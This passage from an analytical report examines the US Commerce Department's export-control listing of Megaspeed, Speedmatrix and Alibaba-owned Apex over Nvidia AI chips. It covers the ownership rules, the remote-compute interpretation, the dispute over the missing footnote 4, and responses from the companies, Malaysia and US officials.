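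Only some of the reported links would meet the Affiliates Rule's ownership test. Speedmatrix is a Malaysian subsidiary of Megaspeed, so the rule would cover it without a separate listing if Megaspeed owns at least half. Two other companies share Megaspeed's name, which suggests common ownership but does not show the percentage. Apex belongs to the Chinese technology group Alibaba, according to NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal*. Megaspeed's listing would not extend to Apex, so BIS had to name Apex to restrict it. Apex's listing does not extend to Alibaba.

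NextShark also relays a report that Megaspeed rented much of its equipment to Alibaba. Under BIS's earlier advice, renting out computing power was not itself an export. But BIS now maintains that chips have always counted as being "for" a Chinese company if that company remotely used more than half of a data centre's computing capacity. On that interpretation, a supplier could have needed a licence in 2024 for chips that Alibaba used from China without owning them, though it is not publicly known whether Alibaba used more than half of any data centre's capacity. Companies that relied on the earlier advice could reasonably object to this interpretation.

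Alibaba called the listing "erroneous" and denied that Apex had ever diverted restricted chips. Megaspeed says it operates lawfully and complies with US export controls, and it has hired outside lawyers for an internal investigation. Malaysia's trade ministry said the country would not be used to get round export controls, and that the ministry would tell data centres there not to host or serve any of the seven companies.

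Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, pointed out that Megaspeed's listing lacked footnote 4, the label that brought chips made in Taiwan under the restrictions on Sophgo. He argued that the listing would therefore do almost nothing to stop Megaspeed from obtaining Nvidia processors, which TSMC makes. A BIS spokesperson rejected this and said that any export of advanced AI chips to Megaspeed was now unlawful, wherever the chips were made, according to Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*.

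BIS has the better argument on the most powerful chips. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* explains that a separate foreign direct product rule already covers these chips worldwide, and that the listing creates a presumption that BIS will refuse a licence. The missing footnote could still matter for weaker chips made abroad, which the separate rule does not cover.

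By late November the Justice Department had not charged Megaspeed. Senator Pete Ricketts, a Republican, asked why the listing had taken so long, and Bessent, the treasury secretary, questioned whether Nvidia had known its client. Nvidia has since formed a committee to oversee export controls. Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed 17 months before BIS named the company in a licence requirement.
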